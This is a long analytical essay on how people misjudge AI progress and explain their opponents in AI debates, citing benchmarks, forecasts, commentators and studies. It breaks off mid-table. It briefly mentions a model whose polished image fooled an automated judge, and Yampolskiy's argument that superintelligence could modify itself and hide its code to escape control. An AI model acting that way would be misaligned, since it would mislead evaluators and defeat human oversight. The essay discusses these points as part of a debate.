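This explanation matters more because AI has recently progressed so quickly. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay or completed to a professional standard, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The typical project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. AI agents received the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human evaluators compared the two results and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of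 the projects.

By summer 2026 the record success rate was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3%, or about 99 of 240 projects. The rate had doubled about four times in just over a year.

In October 2025, AI agents failed at 39 in 40 of the index's freelance projects, and they now complete two in five. A sceptic who said in 2025 that agents couldn't do ordinary freelance projects was therefore right about nearly all of them, but he would be wrong about two in five if he said the same today without checking. He could make that mistake without any change in his motives or intelligence. An enthusiast who said in 2025 that agents could already do such work was wrong then, and later progress doesn't make him right in retrospect. Agents still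 fall short on most of the projects, and the index leaves out some kinds of work, such as jobs that require talking to the client.

A programmer and a musician could also honestly report opposite opinions of AI in the same week, because it does some tasks well and others badly. In the summer tests, agents could finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. The time a project took a professional did not predict whether an AI would fail at it.

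An AI agent's results also depend on the tools it has. The Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, a second AI agent to criticise its drafts, and a budget of $50, or $150 for the most expensive model. Someone who spends ten minutes with a free chatbot will probably get much worse results and may think they have tested AI fairly.

A hasty test can also make AI look more capable than it is. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. The Center for AI Safety had built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators, and set it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%. People who are impressed by a picture and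 don't open the file behind it will make the same mistake, whether or not they want AI to succeed.

Old information and motivated reasoning should lead to different reactions to a new result. Someone whose information is old should change his mind when he sees the current figure. Someone protecting a conclusion will more often find a fault in the index that he did not look for when the score was 2.5%. Hemesath and Tepe's participants had the relevant numbers in front of them, so old information could have misled them only by making them trust the table less, as it did with Greta.

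The two explanations can overlap, because people choose how often to use AI. Among the students Cun studied, frequent users thought better of AI's logic and efficiency than occasional users did. Using AI may have improved their opinion of it, or students with a poor opinion may have avoided using it and so had fewer chances to change their minds.

### Who expected too little?

If dislike of AI were the main reason for underrating it, people with no particular feelings about it should have predicted its progress fairly accurately. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. His conclusion supports his own argument from March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, but he also lists what he got wrong.

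| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI can do 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes people | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
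| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| First solution of an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Typical AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

*Superforecasters* are people with an exceptional record of predicting geopolitical events. Their forecasts and the general public's were the furthest below the actual results. AI experts' forecasts were closer but still too low, and Todd's, though higher than most, were often too low as well.

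This ranking is hard to explain by what the forecasters wanted to be true. Superforecasters have no obvious reason to want AI to fail, and they care about their accuracy more than almost anyone. AI researchers, if anything, have a professional interest in believing their field is about to succeed, yet in late 2024 their median forecast for the mathematical breakthrough was about 28 years too late. Nearly everybody's forecast was low, so a low forecast is poor evidence for several essayists' accusation that AI sceptics are in denial.

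In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted the kind of mathematical progress that AI has since made, and Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus was wrong, but Todd had also thought such a result unlikely, putting the chance of it happening by the end of 2027 at only 7%. To show that Marcus's judgement was motivated, one would have to compare how he treated AI's successes and failures over several years.

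Todd explains his own errors without mentioning motives. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points when he should have thought in multiples. A rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but it looks tiny, so people expect the next rise to be tiny too. They would have made this mistake when the record on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 4.2%.

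Company leaders were the main exception, since they were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well. Their interests can explain this optimism, because bold promises attract investors and staff. But they also see unreleased models before anyone else, which may be why their forecasts were closer than most.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a harsher verdict on bold predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five and counted four as missed, including Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five is a small sample, and the site picks the loudest predictions, which are probably less accurate than average. Much of its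 disagreement with Todd comes from scoring, because the site counts a prediction as missed if it does not come true by its date, while Todd asks how far off it was. An investor who needed the agents in 2025 would care about the date, but someone wondering whether AI company leaders live in a fantasy would want to know that some of their predictions came true late.

Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. In a survey on progress during 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. Respondents to the same survey underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 percentage points. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. So someone could have underestimated AI's abilities and still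 judged its economic effect correctly, which is one reason to ask sceptics which of the two they doubt.

By the end of 2025, Todd had stopped averaging the old trend with the new one and started thinking in multiples, and he says his forecasts were more accurate after that.

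## How do the sides in the AI debate explain one another, and are they right?

Nearly every forecaster underestimated AI, including people with no apparent wish for it to fail. Yet people arguing about AI rarely attribute an opponent's mistake to ordinary error, and prefer to blame motivated reasoning.

### Denial and deliverance

In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists* (2025), the political scientist Yascha Mounk compared AI to the Industrial Revolution and called attempts to play it down "little more than cope", meaning a comforting story. He was especially hard on the New Yorker writer Jia Tolentino, who finds AI "frankly gross" and had never used ChatGPT. He likened her to a 19th-century priest who calls the railway the devil's work and adds that he has never ridden on it.

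The essayist Freddie deBoer replied in *The Rage of the AI Guy* that enthusiasts have a "desperate hunger for deliverance" from ordinary life, with its pointless meetings, student loans and eventual death. He attributes this hunger to dissatisfaction with modern life and people's natural tendency to assume they live at the most important moment in history. He compares AI enthusiasts to earlier believers in a coming transformation, including the Xhosa in southern Africa, who slaughtered their cattle because a girl promised that this would drive out the British, and then starved.

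Both essays also make arguments about AI itself. Mounk describes three kinds of denial. Some people call AI incompetent, and he thinks anyone who has used it can see that this is false. Others call it a "stochastic parrot", a machine that merely predicts likely words, and he answers that a machine that does weeks of skilled work in moments will change the world however it works. A third group points out that AI has not yet raised productivity, and he answers that organisations take a long time to adapt. DeBoer objects that AI still invents facts, which makes it too risky for important work. He also objects that enthusiasts simply assert that the future will go their way, and he wants them to show him the changes.

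Events have since supported each of them on some points. Mounk wrote that AI rivalled all but the most gifted humans in most fields, but in October 2025 the best AI agent still failed at nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. DeBoer described a "perfectly plausible" future in which progress stalls and revenue disappoints, but agents got much better at those projects within a year, and AI companies earned more than forecasters had expected. His demand to see a transformed society has held up better, since AI has not yet had a large effect on employment or economic output. Neither man's theory about the other side's feelings would have helped predict these outcomes.

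DeBoer's theory also fits almost any behaviour. He treats the anger of some enthusiasts as a sign of emotional need, finds "reflexive defensiveness" in cheerful podcasters such as Ezra Klein, and thinks the mocking hosts of another podcast are hiding their insecurity. If anger, good humour and mockery all count as signs of emotional need, then each has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and an enthusiast's manner is almost no evidence of that need. Mounk's "denialism" is also too broad a label, since an economist who says that productivity hasn't risen much yet is not denying anything that has happened.

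DeBoer did make one checkable guess, that Mounk was touchy about Tolentino because Mounk lets AI do most of his writing. Mounk called this libellous, and deBoer added a note saying he believed Mounk's denial but still thought the guess was natural.

### Critics with something to lose

In a 2026 essay, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues attribute motivated reasoning to both AI's makers and its critics. They are a group of professors and students at Boston University that includes the philosopher Joshua May. They think that Musk, Altman and Amodei are not necessarily lying when they predict wonders, and have more likely "drunk their own Kool-Aid". Critics have incentives too, because AI takes work from illustrators, copywriters and translators, makes marking harder for teachers, and may devalue the kind of cleverness that gives academics and writers their status. Kumar and colleagues believe that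 anxious and angry people therefore accept whatever argument against AI they find, and that other writers supply such arguments to get attention. They quote the psychologist Paul Bloom's remark that asking academics about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber.

As evidence, they point out that data centres existed for decades, but environmental objections to them became loud only after people had come to dislike AI for other reasons. They add that artists and intellectuals used to celebrate remixes and file-sharing, and now want strict copyright. Switching standards like this is a good sign of motivated reasoning if the same people do it. But the people who loved Napster in 2000 may not be the ones complaining about AI, and data centres have grown a great deal, which is a legitimate reason to start worrying about them.

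### Bulverism

Kumar and colleagues say that they are not committing the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief by where it came from. In an essay from the 1940s, C. S. Lewis called a version of this mistake *Bulverism*, after an invented character named Ezekiel Bulver. As a boy, Bulver heard his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concluded that nobody needs to refute an opponent, because it is enough to assume that he is wrong and explain how he came to be so silly. Lewis argued that you must show that someone is wrong before you explain what led them to the mistake.

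Lewis gives the example of a man who has done his accounts and believes he has a lot of money in the bank. You might suspect wishful thinking, but to find out whether he is right you have to do the sums yourself, not study his psychology. His wishes matter only if the total is wrong, in which case they may explain the mistake and may help you decide which of his other sums to check.

Mounk and deBoer each try to show that the other side is wrong, so neither is a pure Bulverist. Kumar and colleagues explain their opponents first, but then estimate that a year of heavy chatbot use emits about 11 kg of carbon dioxide. The average American is responsible for 14 tonnes a year, about 1,300 times as much. This is a good answer to anyone who says that ordinary chatbot users seriously harm the climate, whatever that person's motives. It is a weaker answer to the worry that the industry will grow very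 fast, as Kumar and colleagues admit.

They also make a mistake that their own theory doesn't explain. They say that AI models working on their own are "incapable of cutting-edge research", but by September 2026 AI had solved a major open problem in mathematics. It is more likely that they were a few months out of date than that they want AI to be bad at research because some of them are professors.

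### The reaction to Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which he had joined that summer after about three years at OpenAI. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and that they were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving superintelligence.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the post had over 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about a million in its first two days. Some of Coxon's former colleagues supported him. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called his account "broadly accurate". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, said the company had no concrete plan for controlling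 superintelligent systems. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell".

Others attacked Coxon himself. Pearl (2026), in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, called his post a "loud prophecy of doom". The technology writer Karl Bode (2026) wrote in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that such warnings come from people without the experience, wisdom or credentials to make them. He described AI researchers as "overpaid young gentlemen from IT" who got spooked by their own card tricks.

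Bode comes close to Bulverism here. Before he discusses any evidence, he tells his readers how old Coxon is and how briefly he worked at Anthropic. Coxon's youth doesn't make him wrong, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in his seventies, has been giving similar warnings since 2023. When Bode turns to the evidence, he argues that software is not about to become aware in the way humans are. That may be true, but Coxon had warned about self-improving superintelligence, which concerns what machines will be able to do, not whether they have experiences.

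Bode has better points. He thinks the press has ignored the collapse of America's regulators, which he considers a more immediate danger. He accepts that criminals and hostile states will use AI for bioweapons and attacks on power grids, and that the researchers' alarm about automated hacking is largely genuine. But Coxon could be right even if regulators are failing, and their failure would then be worse.

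### Was it a paid campaign?

Bode treated the researchers as foolish, while others accused them of dishonesty. Hartman and colleagues found that Americans see their political opponents as more stupid than evil, but many of Coxon's critics assumed malice from the start.

The researcher Parker Thayer called Coxon's post "the start of a VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion". *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) sets out his case. Well-known AI-risk advocates spread the post in its first minutes, and many of them belong to the same funding networks as the AI companies. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz donates through one such funder, Coefficient Giving, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn partly funds another, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both have invested in Anthropic. Thayer also found it suspicious that the post came so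 close to the release of a radical AI bill. Elon Musk replied that someone had been preparing the ground for this "psy op" for a long time.

The funding is real, but the rest of the evidence is weak. People who fear AI would have shared the post at once whether or not anyone had planned it, so early sharing is almost no evidence of planning. If Congress did regulate AI out of existence, Moskovitz and Tallinn would lose their investments in Anthropic. The same funders existed in February, when Sharma's warning reached about a hundredth as many people as the post did. Lichtenberg's more ordinary explanation for the difference is that polls showed Americans turning against data centres between the two resignations.

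Within days of his "psy op" remark, Musk publicly agreed with Dario Amodei's call to pace AI development. He may have changed his mind, but a person can believe both that activists staged the alarm and that the danger is real.

Lichtenberg also describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an *availability cascade*, in which people find a claim increasingly plausible because they keep hearing it. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, so neither the 100 million views nor any help activists may have given in producing them is evidence of whether Coxon was right.

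Risk advocates do organise and, like supporters of most causes, hold meetings about how to spread their message. In April The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on one such meeting of experts in talking to ordinary people about AI catastrophe, including the former Anthropic engineer Jeffrey Ladish.

Tyler Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), published in the newsletter Model Republic, used keyword searches to collect over 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts that attacked AI safety advocates, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" and linking AI safety to the "woke left". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time, and many of its members worry about AI. All nine lines of attack became much more common immediately after Coxon's resignation.

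Many of the busiest accounts had links to the White House, to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or to political groups that oppose AI regulation. Johnston concluded that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". He admitted that many well-funded groups promote warnings about AI and deserve scepticism too. He also found hostile commentators with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who dismiss the fears as hype.

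His evidence has some of the same weaknesses as Thayer's. One would expect a burst of hostile tweets after a famous resignation, with or without coordination. He searched for attacks on safety advocates but did not search the advocates' own campaign in the same way, so he can't say which side is better organised. One of the nine lines of attack he lists, that existing liability laws make new regulation unnecessary, is an ordinary policy argument. A venture capitalist who posts against regulation may sincerely dislike it.

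The evidence of paid attacks is firmer in one case. The newsletter Obsolete reports that Johnston, who works for the industry watchdog the Midas Project, had earlier caught the group Build American AI paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear the industry's critics. Leading the Future, a political group with ties to the industry, replied that an outside vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had dropped the vendor. This shows that some money reached people who smeared critics, but not that anyone paid for the tweets in September.

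### When do someone's interests matter?

Lewis's rule works for arguments because anyone can check an argument. When people can't check a claim and have to take someone's word for it, they have good reason to ask what that person knows and stands to gain.

Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no concrete plan for controlling superintelligence is testimony of this sort, since outsiders can't look through the company's files. He leads the team that works on the problem, so he should know. The admission embarrasses his employer, which makes it more credible, although it might also help him get a bigger budget. His estimate that AI has a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, however, depends mostly on arguments that outsiders can examine, and his job has little bearing on whether those arguments are good.

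Interests also matter when someone tells the truth but leaves things out. Kumar and colleagues complain that critics talk about chatbots spreading disinformation but ignore the possibility that chatbots are more accurate than the sources they replace. The critics' reports may be true, but their interests are a reason to look for facts on the other side.

The same distinction helps in reading Ben Goertzel's *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, thinks Coxon's fear is heartfelt and his technical ability real. But he objects to the popular story that a programmer became frightened by what he was building. According to Goertzel, Coxon received a scholarship in 2022 from Moskovitz's foundation, through a programme for people who want to improve the long-term future. Goertzel concludes that Coxon belonged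 to the effective-altruism movement before he worked on large AI models, and that he deliberately timed his departure.

If that is true, people should learn less from the resignation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher who joins an AI company with no strong views has a 20% chance of quitting in alarm if the company is reckless and a 2% chance if it is careful. His resignation then has a likelihood ratio of 10, and someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the company was reckless should raise that to 91%. If a researcher who already feared AI would quit in alarm 40% of the time at a reckless company and 20% of the time at a careful one, the ratio is only 2, and the same person should end up at 67%. Coxon's past can therefore make his testimony much weaker evidence of recklessness, but it can't turn it into evidence that the companies are careful.

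Coxon's finances are evidence of his sincerity. He told Axios that he would not profit if his warning raised Anthropic's value, because he had left before his shares vested. Goertzel reports that they would have vested two months later, and someone who wanted money would have waited. But Coxon hopes to work on telling the public what the next few years of AI will look like, so the fame is useful to him.

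Goertzel has a stake too, since a slowdown would be bad for anyone trying to build human-level AI. That is a reason to check his account of the scholarship, though he concedes that checking it is difficult. His figure of $20,159 comes from the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings, and the detailed records no longer seem to be public. But his stake alone is not a reason to dismiss him, because the people who know most about a technology usually build it, sell it or compete with it, and a debate without them would be poorly informed.

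### Where the arguments part ways

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the exact points on which people's arguments about AI conflict, rather than why people believe what they do. They used interviews released between April 2018 and March 2026 on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an American show with many guests from AI. Two language models separately broke down what each guest said about AI's effects into conclusions and premises, and a third combined their work, producing 1,943 conclusions. The models sorted each premise as a definition, a fact, a forecast, a claim about causes or a value judgement.

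The researchers paired each of 87 optimistic conclusions about extinction and similar catastrophes with each of 106 pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs in which both came from the same person. They asked the models whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions, and for 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, or 82%, the models answered no. Of the opposed pairs about AI's effect on jobs, only 37% conflicted, and of those about its effect on human relationships, only 26% did. People who argue about AI companions are therefore often talking about different things.

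The models then looked for the cause of each conflict. A disagreement counted as a *root* if it did not depend on any of the others. The table shows what the roots in the extinction debate were about, and how common each kind of premise was in the arguments.

| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
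| Facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The rest were about definitions. Guests mentioned facts more than anything else, but those facts seldom divided them. Two thirds of the root disagreements were about what will happen or what would cause it.

One of the pairs is Yann LeCun, the optimist among the winners of the 2018 Turing Award, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence in the long run. LeCun argues that the dangers are manageable if AI develops gradually. He expects each person's own AI assistant to block hostile AIs that try to manipulate them, much as a spam filter blocks junk email. He also argues that new technologies have always led to countermeasures, and that breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

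Yampolskiy compares permanently safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would be the most complex software ever written and would have to run without a single bug for a hundred years or more, which no complex software has ever done. It could also change itself and hide parts of its code elsewhere, and if it caused extinction, nobody could try again.

Koçak and colleagues find three root disagreements here:

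1. Will AI's abilities grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up? This is a forecast.
2. If one AI fails catastrophically, can many good AIs repair the damage? This is a question about causes.
3. Does the history of countermeasures apply to disasters from which nobody can recover? The models classed this as factual.

Four of the disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy follow from their disagreement about how fast AI will develop. If they agreed about that, those four would disappear, but the two men would still disagree about whether the damage could be repaired. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. Even if LeCun were vain and Yampolskiy gloomy by nature, all three questions would still need answers. Yampolskiy's argument does not require the machine to be aware, though Bode supposed that such fears do.

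The example also shows how much depends on the models' judgement. The third disagreement is hardly about a fact, since both men could accept the same history and differ only on whether it is a good guide. The two conclusions may not fully contradict each other either, because someone could think the risk from AI is manageable without a guarantee of safety, as most people do about flying. If the models generally read conclusions too strictly, 82% is too high.

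Koçak and colleagues had two people check 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had any reservation about 196 of them. This suggests the extraction was reliable, but it doesn't test whether the models judged conflicts correctly. About three quarters of conclusions rested on at least one premise that the guest never stated. The models supplied these premises by assuming that the guest meant to be coherent, a charitable reading that makes the method unlikely to find anyone incoherent. The method also doesn't assess whether the premises are true, and the researchers make no claims about why anyone holds them.

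One podcast host chose all the guests, who are mostly experts or close to it. Ordinary people who argue about AI online may disagree about present facts much more often, for example because some of them last tried a chatbot two years ago. Mounk's complaint about sceptics who have never used ChatGPT may therefore be true of some of them, and deBoer's complaint may be true of some enthusiasts on Reddit. Neither complaint would describe LeCun or Yampolskiy well.

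### Forecasters who argued for eight weeks

Koçak and colleagues compare their result with an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months. That project also traced the disagreement more to forecasts and beliefs about causes than to morals, and the experts' views barely moved closer together.

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI debate 11 sceptics for eight weeks. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters. According to the institute's 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the typical worried participant finished with a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction by 2100, more than 160 times the typical sceptic's 0.12%. But when the institute asked about a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the two groups gave about 40% and 30%, which means that much of their disagreement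 was about timing.

The two groups seem to have had different views of how quickly the world changes. If they had merely misunderstood each other, eight weeks of explanation would probably have brought them closer together. Bad faith is also a poor explanation, because insincere sceptics would have had no reason to give 30% for the longer period.

Since 2023, AI has progressed faster than superforecasters predicted, and by Todd's count their predictions were among the furthest below the actual results. A sceptic who relied on slow progress should therefore have raised his estimate of the risk this century. How much he should have raised it depends on whether very capable AI would escape control, which is also in dispute, and better benchmark scores are little evidence either way. Causes are the largest source of disagreement in Koçak's interviews. The latest of these took place nearly three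 years after the institute's project, but many were held before it.

### What people think of AI users

DeBoer's guess that Mounk lets AI write for him was an insult only because many people look down on those who use it. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) tested this in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, which reports four experiments with more than 4,400 participants, also described in Dolan (2025), *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In the first, 497 people imagined using either AI or an ordinary software tool at work. Those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to think them lazier and less competent, and were less willing to admit what they had used.

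They were right to expect it. In the second experiment, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, from a colleague or from nobody. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less independent than the employees in either of the other groups. This is a small, everyday example of the fundamental attribution error, because the readers explained the choice of a tool by the user's character. However, they knew almost nothing else about the employees, and Jessica Reif, the lead author, suspects the effect is weaker among people who know each other.

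Some of this lower opinion may be reasonable. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) found that people shown identical computer code rated the engineer's competence 9% lower if they thought AI had helped. Good code is weaker evidence of an engineer's skill if a machine could have written it, so a careful judge should give the engineer less credit. But the penalty was larger for women and older workers, which is harder to justify when the code and the tool were the same. Reif and colleagues, who varied the employee's age, gender and job across 384 descriptions, found no such difference.

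In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people rated invented advertisements for family doctors. They thought doctors who said they used AI were less warm and less competent than those who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The effect was stronger among younger people. According to *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour*, people are also less likely to help a colleague they see as dependent on AI.

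The penalty for using AI depends on the job and on who is judging. In the fourth of Reif's experiments, 1,006 people assessed candidates for tasks such as writing notes by hand or sending personalised emails. Judges who didn't use AI thought candidates who did were lazier, and so less suitable, especially for the handwritten notes. For the emails, people rated AI users as slightly more suitable than other candidates. This looks more like a judgement about which tool suits which job than general contempt for AI users.

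In the third experiment, 1,718 people acted as managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did. Their pay depended on how well the chosen candidate performed, so they had a reason to choose honestly. Managers who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't use it either, while managers who used it often were more likely to prefer daily users. The two groups can't both have been right about which candidates would do better, and each may have been flattering itself or trusting the way of working it knew best.

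## What helps people judge opponents more accurately?

Reif's managers had a financial stake in choosing well and still favoured people who worked the way they did, so wanting to judge accurately is evidently not enough. Many people rely on rules of thumb, and the best-known one for judging opponents is Hanlon's razor, the advice not to attribute to malice what stupidity adequately explains.

### Is Hanlon's razor good advice?

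Ballantyne and Ditto, a philosopher and a psychologist, defined the razor more precisely before asking whether it works. They apply it only when stupidity and malice are both plausible explanations. This excludes someone who gets a simple sum wrong, which nobody would put down to malice, and someone who sees nothing wrong with torture for fun, which nobody would put down to misinformation. When the razor does apply, people should not blame a moral defect if an *epistemic* one, a fault in what someone knows or how they think, would explain the error well enough. Ballantyne and Ditto count misinformation, lapses of attention and misleading circumstances as "stupidity", so even someone who reasons flawlessly can count as "stupid" in this sense.

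Hanlon's razor is the advice to assume stupidity before malice. The main argument for it is that people blame bad motives too readily, as research by Reeder and by Waytz suggests, so the razor should make their judgements more accurate. But it helps only when people are making that error. Ballantyne and Ditto doubt that people's errors in most disputes come from stupidity more than from malice. Often one side is right and has made no error to explain. Some people, such as Pol Pot, do terrible things because they are bad. Richard Nixon's order to break into the office of a whistleblower's psychiatrist was plausibly both stupid and wicked. The razor will therefore make some judgements better and others worse.

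Hartman and colleagues found that Americans already rate their political opponents as more stupid than evil, so Hanlon's razor encourages a judgement they already tend to make. It would still help if they overestimate how many of their opponents are evil.

A charitable person is also easier to exploit. Ballantyne and Ditto suggest that dishonest people may follow the cynical rule "Never admit to malice when stupidity will suffice." An AI company that had deliberately inflated a test score would rather people think it had been careless.

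The direction of a company's errors can help distinguish carelessness from cheating. Careless mistakes should favour the company about half the time. If it has made six mistakes and all six favour it, the probability of that pattern is 1/64 under carelessness and close to 1 under deliberate cheating. Someone who began with a 5% suspicion of cheating (odds of 1 to 19) should now have odds of 64 to 19, or 77%. However, motivated reasoning can produce the same pattern without dishonesty. Employees who sincerely believe in their model may check a disappointing score three times and a flattering one not at all. Distinguishing this from cheating requires other evidence, such as evidence that the company knew of an error and left it uncorrected.

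How suspicious to be also depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If you take an honest blunderer for a cheat, you start a needless quarrel. If you take a cheat for a blunderer, he robs you. Let p be the probability of malice, c the cost of guarding against an honest person and e the cost of trusting a cheat. It pays to be on guard when p × e is greater than (1 − p) × c, which means when

p > c / (c + e)

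If being cheated would be 19 times as harmful to a regulator as carrying out an unnecessary audit, the regulator should audit whenever the chance of cheating is above 5%. It can do so while still believing that the company is probably honest. In an argument with a stranger online, wrongly assuming malice and wrongly assuming good faith may be about equally harmful, in which case the threshold is 50%. Ballantyne and Ditto object that Hanlon's razor favours charity however harmful each mistake would be.

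Ballantyne and Ditto also think it possible, but far from certain, that Hanlon's razor is worth following just because it makes people kinder, even when it makes them less accurate. Calling someone stupid is usually gentler than calling him wicked, though a scientist who prizes her intelligence may disagree. People can also decide that an opponent is stupid *because* he is bad, for instance if he could easily have checked his facts and didn't. Weighing two unflattering explanations can itself make people colder, since experiments by Steven Fein and James Hilton found that suspicion of someone's motives makes people like him less. Ballantyne and Ditto suspect that part of the razor's appeal is that it lets people feel noble for judging their opponents stupid rather than malicious.

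Hanlon's razor doesn't stop people from underrating a capable rival, because it replaces one unflattering explanation with another. Suppose the Musk heckler used to call Musk a crook and now, following the razor, calls him a fool. His forecasts will probably get worse, because he will now tend to expect Musk to fail, when a talented crook may keep winning for years.

The razor also assumes that the opponent is the one who is wrong. Ballantyne and Ditto suggest a second rule, that people should seriously examine their own competence and motives before blaming anyone's error on stupidity or malice. They admit that this is hard on controversial subjects. They also warn that people tend to assume others form beliefs the way they do. If a fact seems obvious to you, a neighbour who denies it can look dishonest even though he may never have come across it, so they suggest asking him.

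### Correcting false beliefs about opponents

Researchers can check some beliefs about opponents against the facts and correct them. Puryear, Kubin and colleagues, in *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides* (2024), asked about 700 Americans what share of each party approved of acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as embezzlement, animal abuse and watching child pornography. On average, respondents guessed 23% for the other party. The real figure was under 5% for both parties, according to Scientific American's *People Overestimate Political Opponents' Immorality*.

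Only about 10 points of this error were specific to opponents. Participants also guessed that 13% of their own party approved, and people tend to overestimate rare things of every kind. Offering participants 50 cents for accurate guesses made no clear difference.

In a later experiment, 202 people read about Jeff, whose politics were strongly opposed to theirs. Half of them also learned that Jeff condemned six of these wrongs. Those who learned this were much less inclined to deny him human qualities such as rationality and self-restraint (3.06 on the researchers' scale, against 3.83 for the others). In a pilot study, 80% of people had said such information would not affect their opinion of anyone.

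In another experiment, 810 people were each given a partner for a puzzle competition. When the partner was a political opponent, 16.7% asked for someone else. Among those who had read that he condemned the six wrongs, 9.8% did, compared with 5.8% when the partner was an ally. Those who had read this also expected him to solve more puzzles (5.7 instead of 5.1), about as many as people expected of an ally. Someone's opinion of tax fraud is very weak evidence of his skill at puzzles. So a low opinion of someone's morals seems to lower people's estimate of his ability, and in this experiment correcting that opinion raised the estimate.

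Puryear and colleagues then tested whether learning about one decent opponent could improve people's view of a whole party. Participants who learned that an opponent condemned all six wrongs estimated that 8.5% of the other party approved of such wrongs, compared with 15.4% among those who learned nothing. Learning that the opponent condemned just one wrong did not change the estimate. The lower estimate is more accurate, but one person is weak evidence about millions. Generalizing in the same way from an unusually wicked opponent would have made participants' estimates less accurate.

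Landry, Schooler and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Explicit Blatant Dehumanization by Correcting Exaggerated Meta-Perceptions*, corrected a different mistake, people's beliefs about how their opponents see them. They used a picture of an ape evolving into a man, on which people rate how evolved a group is from 0 to 100. Simmons (2022), in *Many Americans Don't See Their Political Rivals as People*, reports that Democrats and Republicans rated each other 20 to 30 points below fully human but expected the other side to rate them 60 points below.

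In three experiments with 4,154 people, Landry and colleagues gave some participants a 45-second text explaining that members of each party see the other party's members as more human than those members think. The largest experiment, with 2,127 people, questioned participants again about a week later. The table gives the improvement over people who read nothing, in standard deviations.

| Attitude to the other party | Straight away | A week later |
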